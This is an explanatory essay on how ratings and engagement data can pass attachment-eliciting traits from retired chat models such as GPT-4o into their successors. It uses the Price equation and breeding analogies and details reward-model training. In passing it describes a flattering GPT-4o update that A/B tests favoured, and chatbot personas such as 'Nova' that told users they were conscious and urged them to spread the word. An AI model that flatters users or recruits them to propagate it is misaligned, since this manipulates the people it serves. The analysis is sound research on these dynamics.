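# How preference data can carry attachment-eliciting traits past an AI model's retirement

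## Model retirement, user attachment and the argument in outline

Model retirement is the withdrawal of an AI model from the people who use it. Companies that run chat services such as ChatGPT retire models routinely, mainly because older models take up computing capacity that newer ones need. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after releasing it, according to the company's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Some withdrawals have set off protests from users who had grown attached to a model and did not want it replaced, even by a better one.

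Companies withdraw even well-loved AI models on their own schedule, and protest has seldom kept one available for long. The argument examined here is that users' attachment to a model can still influence what later models are like. While people use a model, the company collects ratings, comparisons and records of use from them, and it draws on these when it trains later models and decides which versions to release. Attachment-eliciting traits are features of a model's conduct, such as warmth, validation, expressed affection and a stable persona, that make users more likely to bond with it. If users reward these traits, the same traits can appear in a later model even if the first has been withdrawn.

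### The retirement of GPT-4o

The question arose with GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other model except ChatGPT's first. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and within days paying subscribers could select GPT-4o again. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his weblog, OpenAI promised "plenty of notice" if it ever did retire the model.

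Free users could not select the restored model. From September 2025, OpenAI switched some conversations on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model, even when the user had selected GPT-4o. The head of ChatGPT confirmed this publicly. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving as its reason that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Campaigners disputed OpenAI's interpretation of that figure because ChatGPT kept moving people to GPT-5, and they had to switch back manually. OpenAI removed the model on the announced date, but business and education customers kept it in their custom assistants until 3 April.

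OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o through its API, which lets developers send prompts to a model from their own software. Developers mostly use snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions of a model. Wu notes that the last version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT never received a snapshot. Developers could reach it only as chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI shut down on 17 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the oldest snapshot, from the launch day in May 2024, was due to close on 23 October 2026. By mid-November it was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests it closed on schedule. Two snapshots remained on the list, both due to close on 14 January 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced that date three months ahead, although its policy promises six, and gave no reason.

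Users have kept campaigning since OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports 23,930 signatures on the main petition in October 2026. It also describes how the demands shrank. In August 2025 users wanted the model back, and OpenAI restored it, which is still the campaign's only success. That autumn they asked OpenAI to stop substituting another model for it. By February 2026 some were asking for its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that others could run it. In July 2026 a coalition statement asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the weights. OpenAI had not replied.

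### What the protesters were attached to

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the #keep4o hashtag, written from 381 accounts during the first nine days of the protest (6 to 14 August 2025). Two researchers coded all the posts by hand. Of all the posts, about 27% expressed relational attachment, meaning that the writer treated the model as a companion or a source of comfort. About 13% expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning that the writer had built a way of working that relied on the model and lost it overnight. About 6% expressed both. Well over half of the posts fitted none of the study's ten codes. Among the rest, about two thirds expressed relational attachment.

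The posts show that users could become attached to one particular model. One user had named the model Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others described a steady presence that did not judge them, and several used the language of mourning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said one reason for the attachment was that some users had never had anyone support them before. Those users had told the company this, and he found it heartbreaking.

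Part of the outcry was about how OpenAI had removed the model, not only about attachment to it. Lai found that 27.7% of posts complaining of a loss of choice used the language of rights and consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts, while the use of grief language showed no reliable difference. A company could therefore avoid some of the anger by leaving old models in the menu for longer. Lai also warns that people write such posts for an audience, and that 381 accounts on one platform may not resemble the users who said nothing.

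Wu's later study is broader but uses a coarser method. It covers 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model the posts were about, to sort them according to a written codebook. About 22,900 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count under two headings.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
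|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | 36.7% |
| Interaction style and response quality | 30.6% |
| User rights and legitimacy | 29.3% |
| Lack of an equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11.4% |

Of the posts that praised GPT-4o's style or the quality of its responses, 42% also appealed to trust or to the relationship. This overlap does not show that one caused the other, but it is consistent with a model's manner being a large part of what people bond with. A company can train that manner into another model, which is easier than passing on a user's shared history with the original.

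Neither study shows how common attachment was among ChatGPT's users as a whole, because both drew on people who had joined a campaign. The argument does not require attachment to be common. Most people who press a thumbs-up button liked a reply but are not attached to the model. If their mild liking for warm replies pushes training in the same direction as the strong feelings of a few, the number of petitioners is a poor guide to the total effect on training. One critic of the #Keep4o campaign, whose view VentureBeat reported, took the campaign as evidence of how good GPT-4o had become at catering to preferences. That may be right, but the signatures are not enough to establish it, because they record only that some people cared a great deal.

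### Forms of retirement

"Retired" covers several situations, and they differ in whether anyone can still talk to the model.

| Form | What users can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of default status | Pick the model from a menu, if their plan allows it | GPT-4o for paying subscribers, August 2025 to February 2026 |
| Removal from the app | Reach it only through software that uses the API | GPT-4o's dated snapshots after 13 February 2026 |
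| Removal from the API | Nothing, unless the company sells them dedicated capacity | chatgpt-4o-latest after 17 February 2026 |
| Archived weights | Nothing, until the company puts the model back into service | Claude models that Anthropic no longer offers |
| Deleted weights | Nothing, for good | The outcome that GPT-4o's campaigners asked OpenAI to rule out |

Deleting a model's weights is final, unlike closing its API. A company cannot simply train the same model again, because chance factors shift a model's personality with every training run, according to an OpenAI developer whose remarks are reported in The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. GPT-4o's exact character exists only in its weights, but many different sets of weights can produce a more general trait, such as warmth or a readiness to praise.

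Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has gone furthest in promising to keep weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, for at least as long as the company exists. It listed the loss to users who value a specific model among the drawbacks of retirement, but said it still retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them to the public grow roughly in line with their number. Keeping the weights is cheap by comparison, and Anthropic called the promise a small first step. On its *Model deprecations* page, it also says it hopes to make past models publicly available again someday.

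An archived model collects no new ratings because nobody sends prompts to a model that the company is not running. The company may still have records of what users thought of the model while it was in service, but neither archiving nor deleting the weights changes those records. The choice between the two therefore matters much less for what later models will be like than it does to the people who want their companion back.

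A model can remain in use after its formal retirement. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying subscribers, and through the API on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. People can therefore still talk to it and react to what it writes. Users' affection can also help keep a model available, since Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because so many users and researchers loved its character. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

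### How user feedback enters training

A chat model starts as a text predictor, trained on a very large body of writing until it can continue almost any passage. It develops a settled way of treating users only in post-training. OpenAI described its post-training procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response, and the weight given to each shapes the model's behaviour.

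Preference data are records of which responses people liked, such as thumbs up or down, emoji reactions, and choices between two answers shown side by side. Engagement data are records of use, such as how long a conversation lasted or whether the person came back the next day. A company can infer from engagement data what people liked without asking them.

A model writes too many trial responses in training for people to score them all. Companies therefore train a separate reward model, which learns from preference or engagement data to predict which responses people would favour. Its scores stand in for human judgements. It can also score text written after companies collected the data, including text from a chat model that did not exist at the time.

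In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a model to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before a release and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Unlike a reward model, which scores single responses during training, an A/B test compares whole versions after training and helps the company decide which one to release. Good A/B test results helped persuade OpenAI to release the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days in April 2025.

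Developers use both tools to update a model during its life as well as to train its successor. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, each with new post-training aimed at personality and helpfulness. The model that people fought to keep that August had therefore already been adjusted several times.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

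1. Users reward certain traits in a chat model, among them some that make people more likely to bond with it.
2. Companies record those rewards as preference data and engagement data.
3. The records shape successors, the later models or versions that take over a retired model's users.
4. Retirement removes a model. It does not remove the records, and it does not remove the users.
5. So limits on keeping a model alive do not by themselves limit selection on the traits.

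Selection on a trait means any process, intended or not, that makes the trait more common or stronger in later models because versions or responses with the trait did better.

The first three steps are empirical, and the public evidence for them is uneven. Step 2 is the easiest to establish, since OpenAI has described collecting such records. For step 3, OpenAI has said only in general terms that feedback about GPT-4o shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, without specifying what kind of feedback or how much it counted. Step 1 is the most open to doubt. The #Keep4o posts show that some people prized GPT-4o's manner, but training draws on aggregate feedback, which might reward accuracy or brevity far more. OpenAI has conceded that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, but agreeableness only partly overlaps with the traits behind attachment.

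Only the first sentence of step 4 is true by definition. Whether a company keeps the records depends on its storage and its rules, and whether the users stay is also a question of fact. OpenAI reopens old GPT-4o conversations in a later model, which makes staying the easiest option, and in Wu's sample only 2.3% of the posts that could be coded were mainly about alternatives. But some campaigners published screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions, and the users most attached to a model are presumably the most likely to leave when it is retired.

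The argument can hold even if one half of that step fails. If a company destroyed every record from a retired model's time in service, its current users would still rate the successor, and if they still liked warmth, they would reward it there (renewed selection). If every attached user left instead, old ratings and the reward models built from them could still influence the next round of training (carry-over). The pressure on the traits would end only if both channels closed, or if the company stopped letting such data guide its training and releases.

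This argument does not imply that later models will be warmer or more flattering than GPT-4o, because a company can train against a trait that its users reward. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o partly because it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". This was a training decision, which OpenAI could have made while keeping GPT-4o available.

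## Selection on models and selection on traits

The term "selection" comes from evolutionary biology, where researchers have long disputed whether it acts on genes, organisms or groups. With chat models, selection can similarly act on models or on traits. OpenAI selected among models when it retired GPT-4o. Users who give a thumbs-up to a warm reply, and a company that trains on their ratings, are selecting for a trait, which can reappear in any number of models. Biologists have worked out fairly precisely how the two kinds of selection relate, and their methods help determine when retiring a model affects the traits of later ones.

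### The conditions for selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations. While all three hold, the population evolves. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he named culture as one possibility. He also did not require resources to be scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the population.

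Chat models meet the first condition easily, since one model can give many different replies to the same prompt. Whether they meet the other two depends on what users like and on whether training makes later replies resemble the ones users liked.

The effect of a death on selection also depends on when it happens. Lewontin traced selection on individuals to differences in when they die and breed. A gene that kills its carriers before they breed disappears with them, but a gene that kills them afterwards has already passed to their offspring. Biologists explain part of ageing this way. Huntington's disease, for example, usually appears in middle age, when many carriers already have children, so natural selection has done little to remove the gene. A late death can still slightly affect what later generations inherit, because in some species the old help feed the young.

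For a chat model, supplying training data is the counterpart of breeding. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for over a year when OpenAI first removed it, so the company had plenty of time to collect ratings of its replies. Unlike an animal that becomes too old to breed, a model can supply data for as long as people use it, so each extra month in service may add to its influence. Retirement is like dying after reproducing only if the company has already collected the data it will use.

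### What passes from one model to the next

When a deer dies, the genes that made it swift may live on in the herd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) explains two terms that Richard Dawkins based on this fact. A replicator is anything that leaves copies of itself, such as a gene. A vehicle is a fairly distinct object, such as a deer, that houses replicators and helps to spread them. The philosopher David Hull tightened both definitions. He required a replicator to pass on its structure directly, and he replaced the vehicle with the "interactor", which interacts with its environment as a whole and whose success or failure determines which replicators spread.

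A chat model fits the role of vehicle or interactor well, because users meet it as a whole and the petitioners want to save it as a whole. The replicator is harder to identify. A company can copy a model's weights perfectly, but that produces more of the same model, not a successor. A thumbs-up steers a training run that builds warmth afresh in a different set of weights instead of copying it, so by Hull's definition, transmission through ratings has no replicator. The closest thing to one is a reply that a company reuses as an example for the next model to imitate.

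Dawkins also distinguished germ-line replicators, which can have an endless line of descendants, from dead-end ones. The DNA in a chicken's egg is a germ-line replicator, while the DNA in its wing is a dead-end one. A similar distinction applies to a chat model's replies. A reply that a user rated and the company stored may influence later models, but one that nobody rated or stored is a dead end, however much it meant to the person who read it. Archived weights are also a dead end unless the company trains something from them.

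Selection does not require a true replicator under George Price's definition, so the lack of one need not be a serious problem. *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), written around 1971 and published after his death, describes selection as a process that turns one set of things into a corresponding set, with the amounts in the new set related non-randomly to some property of the old. One of Price's examples is Mussorgsky's *Pictures at an Exhibition*. Mussorgsky chose some of the pictures at an exhibition and wrote more bars of music about some than about others. Although the music does not copy the pictures, one could still measure whether he favoured, say, the gloomy ones. Training on ratings works in much the same way. Some of the old replies influence the new model's replies more than others do, even if the company has copied none of the old ones.

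Price's definition of selection covers both deliberate choice and blind natural processes, but excludes random picking. Retirement is therefore selection on warmth only if warm models tend to be retired earlier or later than cool ones. OpenAI said it was removing GPT-4o because few people still chose it, and Anthropic retires models because serving many of them is expensive. If a company's reasons are unrelated to warmth, retirement is not selection on warmth, even when the retired model is warm.

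*The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) builds on Price's definition to describe two forms of selection in society. Subset selection picks some members from an existing set, and generative selection also creates new members. Deciding which models to keep in the menu is subset selection. Training a new model on the replies that users liked is closer to generative selection, and it can spread a trait to models that did not exist when users rated the replies.

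### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Users could make later models warmer without caring about warmth. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. In one of Sober's examples, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor retells it, someone runs marbles through a filter with round holes. All the round marbles are red, and none of the square ones are. Only red marbles come through, so there is selection of red marbles. But the filter selects for shape, since a round green marble would have passed too.

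Sober says there is selection for a trait when having it causes greater reproductive success. He points out that biologists can test this by changing one trait without changing the other trait that comes with it. To find out whether hearts evolved because they pump blood or because they make a thumping noise, they could muffle the noise and see whether the animal does any worse. The equivalent test for warmth is to write warm and cool versions of the same answer and ask users to rate both. If the ratings are equal, users were rewarding something that usually comes with warmth, such as a fuller answer.

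Warmth could spread even if users value only thoroughness. If warm replies are usually more thorough, and the next model is trained on whole replies, it may become warmer as well as more thorough. Whether users value warmth itself matters more when a company wants to stop the spread. The company can break a mere correlation by rewarding thorough answers that are not warm, but if users like warmth for its own sake, they will approve somewhat less of a cooler model.

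Attachment may itself be a by-product of selection for something else. Users may reward a warm reply simply because it is pleasant to read, and some of them may later become attached to a model that gives many such replies. The traits behind the attachment can then spread even if nobody wants or notices it. Price described a similar case, in which a prospector who picks samples for their visible gold also gathers the silver in the same ore.

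### The Price equation

Price also put his account of selection into an equation, which splits any change in the average of a trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains that biologists usually apply the equation to parents and offspring, but the "parents" can be any set of things and the "offspring" any later set that derives from them.

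- z is the value of the trait in each parent, for example warmth on a scale from 0 to 1. The bar in z̄ marks an average, so Δz̄ is the change in average warmth from parents to offspring.
- w is fitness, meaning a parent's share of the offspring divided by its share of the parents. A parent with a third of the starting population and half of the offspring has a fitness of 1.5. Average fitness is always 1.
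- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if there is no such association. Gardner calls this the selection term.
- Δz is the difference between a parent and its own offspring. E(w Δz) is the average of that difference, with each parent counted in proportion to its fitness. This is the transmission term, and it covers every change that does not come from some parents leaving more offspring than others.

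To derive the result, let q be each parent's share of the population. Its share of the offspring is qw, and the trait value of its offspring is z + Δz. The new average is the sum of qw(z + Δz) over all parents, and the old average is the sum of qz. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives two terms. The first is the average of wz minus the average of z, which equals the covariance of w and z because average fitness is 1. The second is the average of w Δz.

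These steps don't depend on biology or on any assumption about how the trait works, so some critics find the equation empty. They compare it to a footballer who says his team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing, but values it as a general definition of selection. For AI models, the equation cannot establish that users reward warmth or that companies train on users' ratings. If both are true, it separates the effect of users' choices from the effect of everything a developer does to the model afterwards.

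### A worked example

Suppose a company offers three models, which people use equally. Model A is warm, B is moderate and C is cool. The company collects the replies that users liked and trains the next generation of models on them.

| Model | Warmth (z) | Share of use | Share of liked replies | Fitness (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | one third | 50% | 1.5 |
| B | 0.5 | one third | 30% | 0.9 |
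| C | 0.1 | one third | 20% | 0.6 |

Average warmth starts at 0.50. If the new models match the liked replies exactly, their average warmth is 50% of 0.9, plus 30% of 0.5, plus 20% of 0.1, or 0.62. The transmission term is then zero, so the whole rise of 0.12 is the selection term.

Training is unlikely to copy traits this exactly, since a company also uses other data and has other aims. If only half of each model's difference from the average reaches the next generation, replies that derive from A have a warmth of 0.7 instead of 0.9, and those that derive from C have 0.3 instead of 0.1. The selection term is still 0.12, but the transmission term is now −0.06, so average warmth rises to 0.56.

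Now the company retires A. The result depends on when it does so.

| When the company retires A | Average warmth before training | After full transmission | After half transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| After collecting the liked replies | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Before collecting them | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

If the company retires A after collecting the data, the retirement doesn't affect the next generation. If it retires A before then, B supplies 60% of the liked replies and C supplies 40%. The next generation is then much cooler than it would have been, but still warmer than the average of B and C, because selection still favors warmth.

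Price's equation also explains the size of the drop. The selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line of fitness against the trait. When the company retires A early, the variance falls from about 0.107 to 0.04, while the slope falls only from 1.125 to 1. Users have less variety to choose from, but they prefer warmth almost as strongly as before. The example assumes that A's former users either leave or rate B and C as everyone else does. If they stay and are unusually fond of warm replies, the slope could rise.

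The example makes retirement look more effective than it is, because it treats each model as having a single level of warmth. A real model gives both warm and cool replies. If A, B and C are instead three styles of reply from the same model, the arithmetic is the same, but retiring the model no longer removes the warm style. Its successor will also produce a range of replies, and users can again prefer the warmer ones.

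Selection can therefore act on replies and models at once, sometimes in opposite directions. Lewontin describes an example in the mould *Aspergillus*. A mutant particle spreads inside the cell by suppressing the normal one, but a mould that has only mutant particles dies. Selection among particles favours the mutant, and opposing selection among moulds balances it. Likewise, a company might keep withdrawing its warmest models while its training still rewards the warmest replies from those that remain.

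### Carry-over and renewed selection

The example shows both ways a trait could persist after a model's retirement. If the company retires A after collecting its preference data, the influence of A's liked replies is carry-over. If it retires A before then, the rise in warmth comes from renewed selection, because users still prefer B to C. In practice both could happen at once, and anyone who sees only a warm successor cannot tell which produced the warmth.

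Timing can help show whether a successor's warmth comes from renewed selection among its own users. If the successor is already as warm as the retired model before any of its users have tried it, renewed selection is not the cause. If it starts out cool and grows warmer with each update that uses new ratings, renewed selection is the better explanation. This evidence is imperfect because companies try out models on some users before release, a reward model trained on old ratings may still be scoring replies during later updates, and developers may deliberately make a model warmer.

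An experiment would be more reliable. A company could train four versions of a successor from the same starting point. One would use both the old records and feedback from current users, one only the old records, one only the current feedback, and one neither. The effect of the old records would measure carry-over, and the effect of the current feedback would measure renewed selection. Outsiders cannot run this experiment because they have neither the records nor the models.

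Outsiders could look for shared quirks instead. Biologists infer common descent from shared details that serve no purpose, because two species can separately evolve a useful trait like a streamlined shape but are unlikely to separately evolve the same useless one. Warmth is like the streamlined shape, since any company whose users like it might develop a warm model independently. If a successor repeated a retired model's odd turns of phrase, and its own users had never rewarded them, that would suggest carry-over. The absence of such quirks would prove little, because ratings can pass on a general preference for warmth without the phrases that first expressed it.

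The channel matters because deleting old records stops only carry-over. But the retired model may also influence renewed selection. People who spent a year with a warm model may have learned to expect warmth, and may rate a cooler successor lower for lacking it. The company's new data would then reflect a taste that the old model helped form.

### Selection through published text

Users can influence later models through published text as well as ratings. The AI researcher Raymond Douglas has described how this can form a loop. A language model can play a vast number of characters, or personas. When one of them catches people's attention, they post its replies and discuss them. Some of that text ends up in the training data of later models, which makes the character easier for those models to produce, and people who have read about it are more likely to look for it. Anthropic has given a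 compatible account of training, in which a model first learns from text to simulate many characters, and the assistant that users meet is one of them.

Douglas illustrates the pressure by comparing two personas. Some chatbots, often calling themselves Nova, have told users that they were conscious and wanted people to spread the word. Douglas imagines another persona, Stella, which also believes it is conscious but says it isn't and asks the user to delete the conversation. Stella might be just as common as Nova, but nobody would hear about it, so it would not appear in the next round of training data. Loud and provocative characters therefore have an advantage. According to Douglas, Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, later turned up in Meta's Llama models, though Meta had no part in making it.

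The ratings route favors replies that users liked, while the text route favors replies they found worth sharing, sometimes because the replies were alarming. A model that quietly comforts someone every evening may collect many good ratings and never appear in a post. If attachment mostly grows in private conversations like these, ratings and usage data should account for more of the selection on the traits behind it than published text does.

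Retirement also affects the two routes differently. The company that collected the ratings owns them and can delete them or stop using them, but the posts are public and any developer can train on them. Retirement may even add to the posts, since a protest produces a lot of writing about the model people want back. Many of the #Keep4o posts that Wu collected describe what their authors loved about GPT-4o.

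In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas extended the idea by comparing self-spreading personas to parasites. He argued that the replicator is an underlying pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. On this view, a persona can be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it spreads at its users' expense. Douglas expected the harm to depend on how a pattern spreads, because a persona that relies on a long private relationship can't continue unless the user keeps functioning, whereas a pattern in training data can spread regardless of what happens to the user after they upload the text.

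He also said that it would count against his argument if the personas in late 2026 still had the same style and the same kind of user as at first, because selection on them would then probably have been weak. The evidence so far is thin and consists of impressions rather than counts, from the comments on *Persona Parasitology*. The moderator of a Reddit forum estimated that posts inspired by such personas had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number. Another commenter, who had tracked individual cases, found only about half still active. A third thought that new cases had largely stopped appearing when GPT-4o was retired. If these impressions are right, this phenomenon depended more on one model than on text in circulation, and retirement did more to reduce it than Douglas's loop would suggest.

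### Limits of the evolutionary analogy

One commenter on *Persona Parasitology* rejected the whole comparison with evolution. The commenter argued that models come from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its score. Models do not breed, on this view, and nobody copies their weights with small errors for selection to work on. Another commenter objected that an AI system can improve a message directly, without waiting for selection. Douglas replied that there is a middle ground between blind evolution and careful design. People passed on ways of preparing food for generations without knowing why they worked, and much of the improvement came from selection.

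Gradient descent is closer to selection than the first of these commenters implied, although models are unlike organisms. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) derives both selection and gradient descent from Price's equation. In a varied population, the selection term depends on how much the individuals vary and on how steeply success rises with the trait. If the variation shrinks until only one set of values is left, that slope becomes the gradient that a training program follows. Frank presents this as a way of dividing up change that applies to both processes, so it gives no reason to expect chatbots to behave like animals. But it does allow us to describe selection on a trait in training without assuming that models have offspring.

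A more serious difference is that developers choose the training objective, whereas no one chooses what counts as fitness for a deer. A company decides whether to count the replies users liked, and how much weight to give them relative to accuracy or safety. If it gives them no weight, users may still love warmth, but their preference won't affect the next model through this route. The pressure in the worked example is therefore partly a company policy, which the company can change without retiring a model.

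A chat model may also have only a handful of successors before its maker changes the whole approach, while evolution usually takes many generations to add up small effects into large ones. But strong selection can produce large effects in a few generations. Lewontin cites evening primroses in which pollen with one version of a gene has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over pollen with the other, enough to make the weaker version ten times rarer in 2.3 generations. In the worked example, liked replies from A outnumber those from C by 2.5 to 1 after one round. There are also more rounds than released models, since OpenAI updated GPT-4o five times in its first year, and each training run consists of many small adjustments.

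The analogy is weakest where developers edit traits directly. They can instruct a model to be less effusive, or train it on cooler examples, regardless of what users prefer. In Frank's version of the equation, such a change belongs to a part of the bias term that does not depend on performance. Suppose the company in the worked example trains on the liked replies and then lowers the warmth of every new model by 0.2. Average warmth falls from 0.50 to 0.42, although the selection term is still +0.12.

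In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated the same situation with songs. In one scenario, each generation of 1,000 singers learned from the one before, and singers with complicated songs attracted more pupils, so selection favoured complicated songs. But the pupils forgot some of the surprising parts and replaced them with something more obvious, and over 20 generations the songs became simpler. Complexity fell almost identically in two other simulations, in one because singers with simple songs attracted more pupils and in the other through forgetting alone.

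Nettle's result is a reason not to infer selection from a trend alone. A successor may be less warm than the model it replaced even though users still reward warmth, because the developer trained more strongly against it. A successor may also be warmer because the developer wanted it to be. To identify selection, one has to measure how ratings vary with warmth. A developer who makes a model less warm once, then resumes training on ratings that favour warmth, should expect some of the warmth to return.

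Nettle also doubts that "inheritance" is the right word where influence comes from many sources and runs in both directions. He quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who remarks that if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all. A new chat model may draw on ratings of several older models, examples by hired writers and a large part of the internet, so it is often impossible to say how much of its warmth comes from any one of them. The argument about retirement doesn't depend on tracing a trait to its source, because it concerns how common the trait is. But carry-over from a single model such as GPT-4o may be very hard to measure.

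### Breeding as a closer comparison

Animal breeding avoids several of these difficulties because a breeder chooses the objective, works with few generations and can change course. Breeding also has a direct counterpart to carry-over. Dairy farmers inseminate cows with frozen semen from dead bulls, so a bull can still influence the herd after it dies. The half-transmission case in the worked example uses the breeders' standard formula, in which the expected change equals the selection term multiplied by the share of the difference that offspring inherit. Half of 0.12 gives the rise of 0.06.

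In this comparison, the breeder could be the user or the developer. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders set out to change a breed, from unconscious selection, in which people change it without meaning to by keeping and breeding the animals they like best. A user who likes a warm reply is like Darwin's unconscious breeders, while a developer who decides how warm the next model should be is selecting methodically. But a developer who trains on total approval without checking which traits earn it leaves much of that choice to users, who don't know they are making it.

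Breeding, if it includes unconscious selection, is therefore the better analogy for most of what happens between a chat model and its successor. It also shows why retiring a model can achieve little on its own. A farmer who wants calmer cattle gains little by slaughtering an aggressive bull while still using its stored semen. Throwing the semen away would help, but if buyers at every market still pay more for aggressive animals, the farmer must also stop choosing which ones to breed by price.

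## How ratings and engagement become a training signal

A user's thumbs-up affects a chat model only after the company turns it into a label, trains a reward model on many such labels, and uses that model's scores to train the chat model. The company's choices at each step affect which traits the training favours. Meta has described this sequence in unusual detail for its Meta AI assistant and for the characters people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

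### From a tap to a label

People who use Meta AI can press and hold one of its replies and add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues turned these hearts into a training signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. The hearts cluster in certain kinds of conversation, such as those where people bond with the AI or get help with personal writing, and people often add one to end a chat warmly.

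The Meta team chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether someone would keep using the product. The team compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These correlations may not be causal, since someone who already likes chatbots may both give more hearts and come back. Still, preference data and engagement data can overlap, because a company may choose a measure of liking for its ability to predict use.

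The people who leave feedback may not be typical users. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026) describes how academic researchers and eBay evaluated the feedback tools in current products. The tools were often hard to find or unclearly worded, and their designers had often paid little attention to what users would gain from using them. People who rate replies anyway are probably more likely than other users to have strong feelings about them.

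Companies can also infer labels from behaviour, such as whether the user sends another message or asks the chatbot to try again. In OpenClaw-RL, a framework built by researchers at Princeton, an evaluation model reads the user's next message and classes the preceding reply as good, bad or neutral, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*. A user who asks the same question again, for instance, was presumably dissatisfied. Such a method could produce a label from almost every exchange, instead of one in a thousand.

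Privacy settings limit which conversations a company can use. The setting that lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models is on by default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans and off by default for business and education plans. These details come from *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai about an investigation by the American outlet 404 Media. People who use ChatGPT for companionship are more likely to do so on a personal plan than on an employer's, so most of them supply data unless they opt out.

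The Meta team assembled a million examples from its logs. Each contained up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message, the assistant's reply, and a label of 1 if the reply got a heart or 0 if not. A zero is weak evidence of dislike, because most people who enjoy a reply never add a heart. At the natural rate, only about a thousand of the million examples would have had hearts, and a reward model could have been right 99.9% of the time by always predicting none. The team therefore raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%.

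### Training the reward model

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. The Meta team took a small version of Llama 3, the company's openly released model, and replaced the part that outputs words with one that outputs a single number, u. A standard function converts this number into p, the predicted probability that the reply will get a heart:

p = σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Training then adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the binary cross-entropy loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the labels:

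L = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

Here s is the label, which is 1 if the reply got a heart and 0 if it didn't. When s is 1, only the first term counts, so the loss is about 2.3 if the model predicted a 10% chance of a heart and about 0.1 if it predicted 90%. When s is 0, only the second term counts, and the two losses are reversed. Over many examples, the model learns to give high scores to replies with features associated with hearts.

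If the data are side-by-side choices, companies generally use a loss based on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a score, r, and assumes that the chance of someone preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

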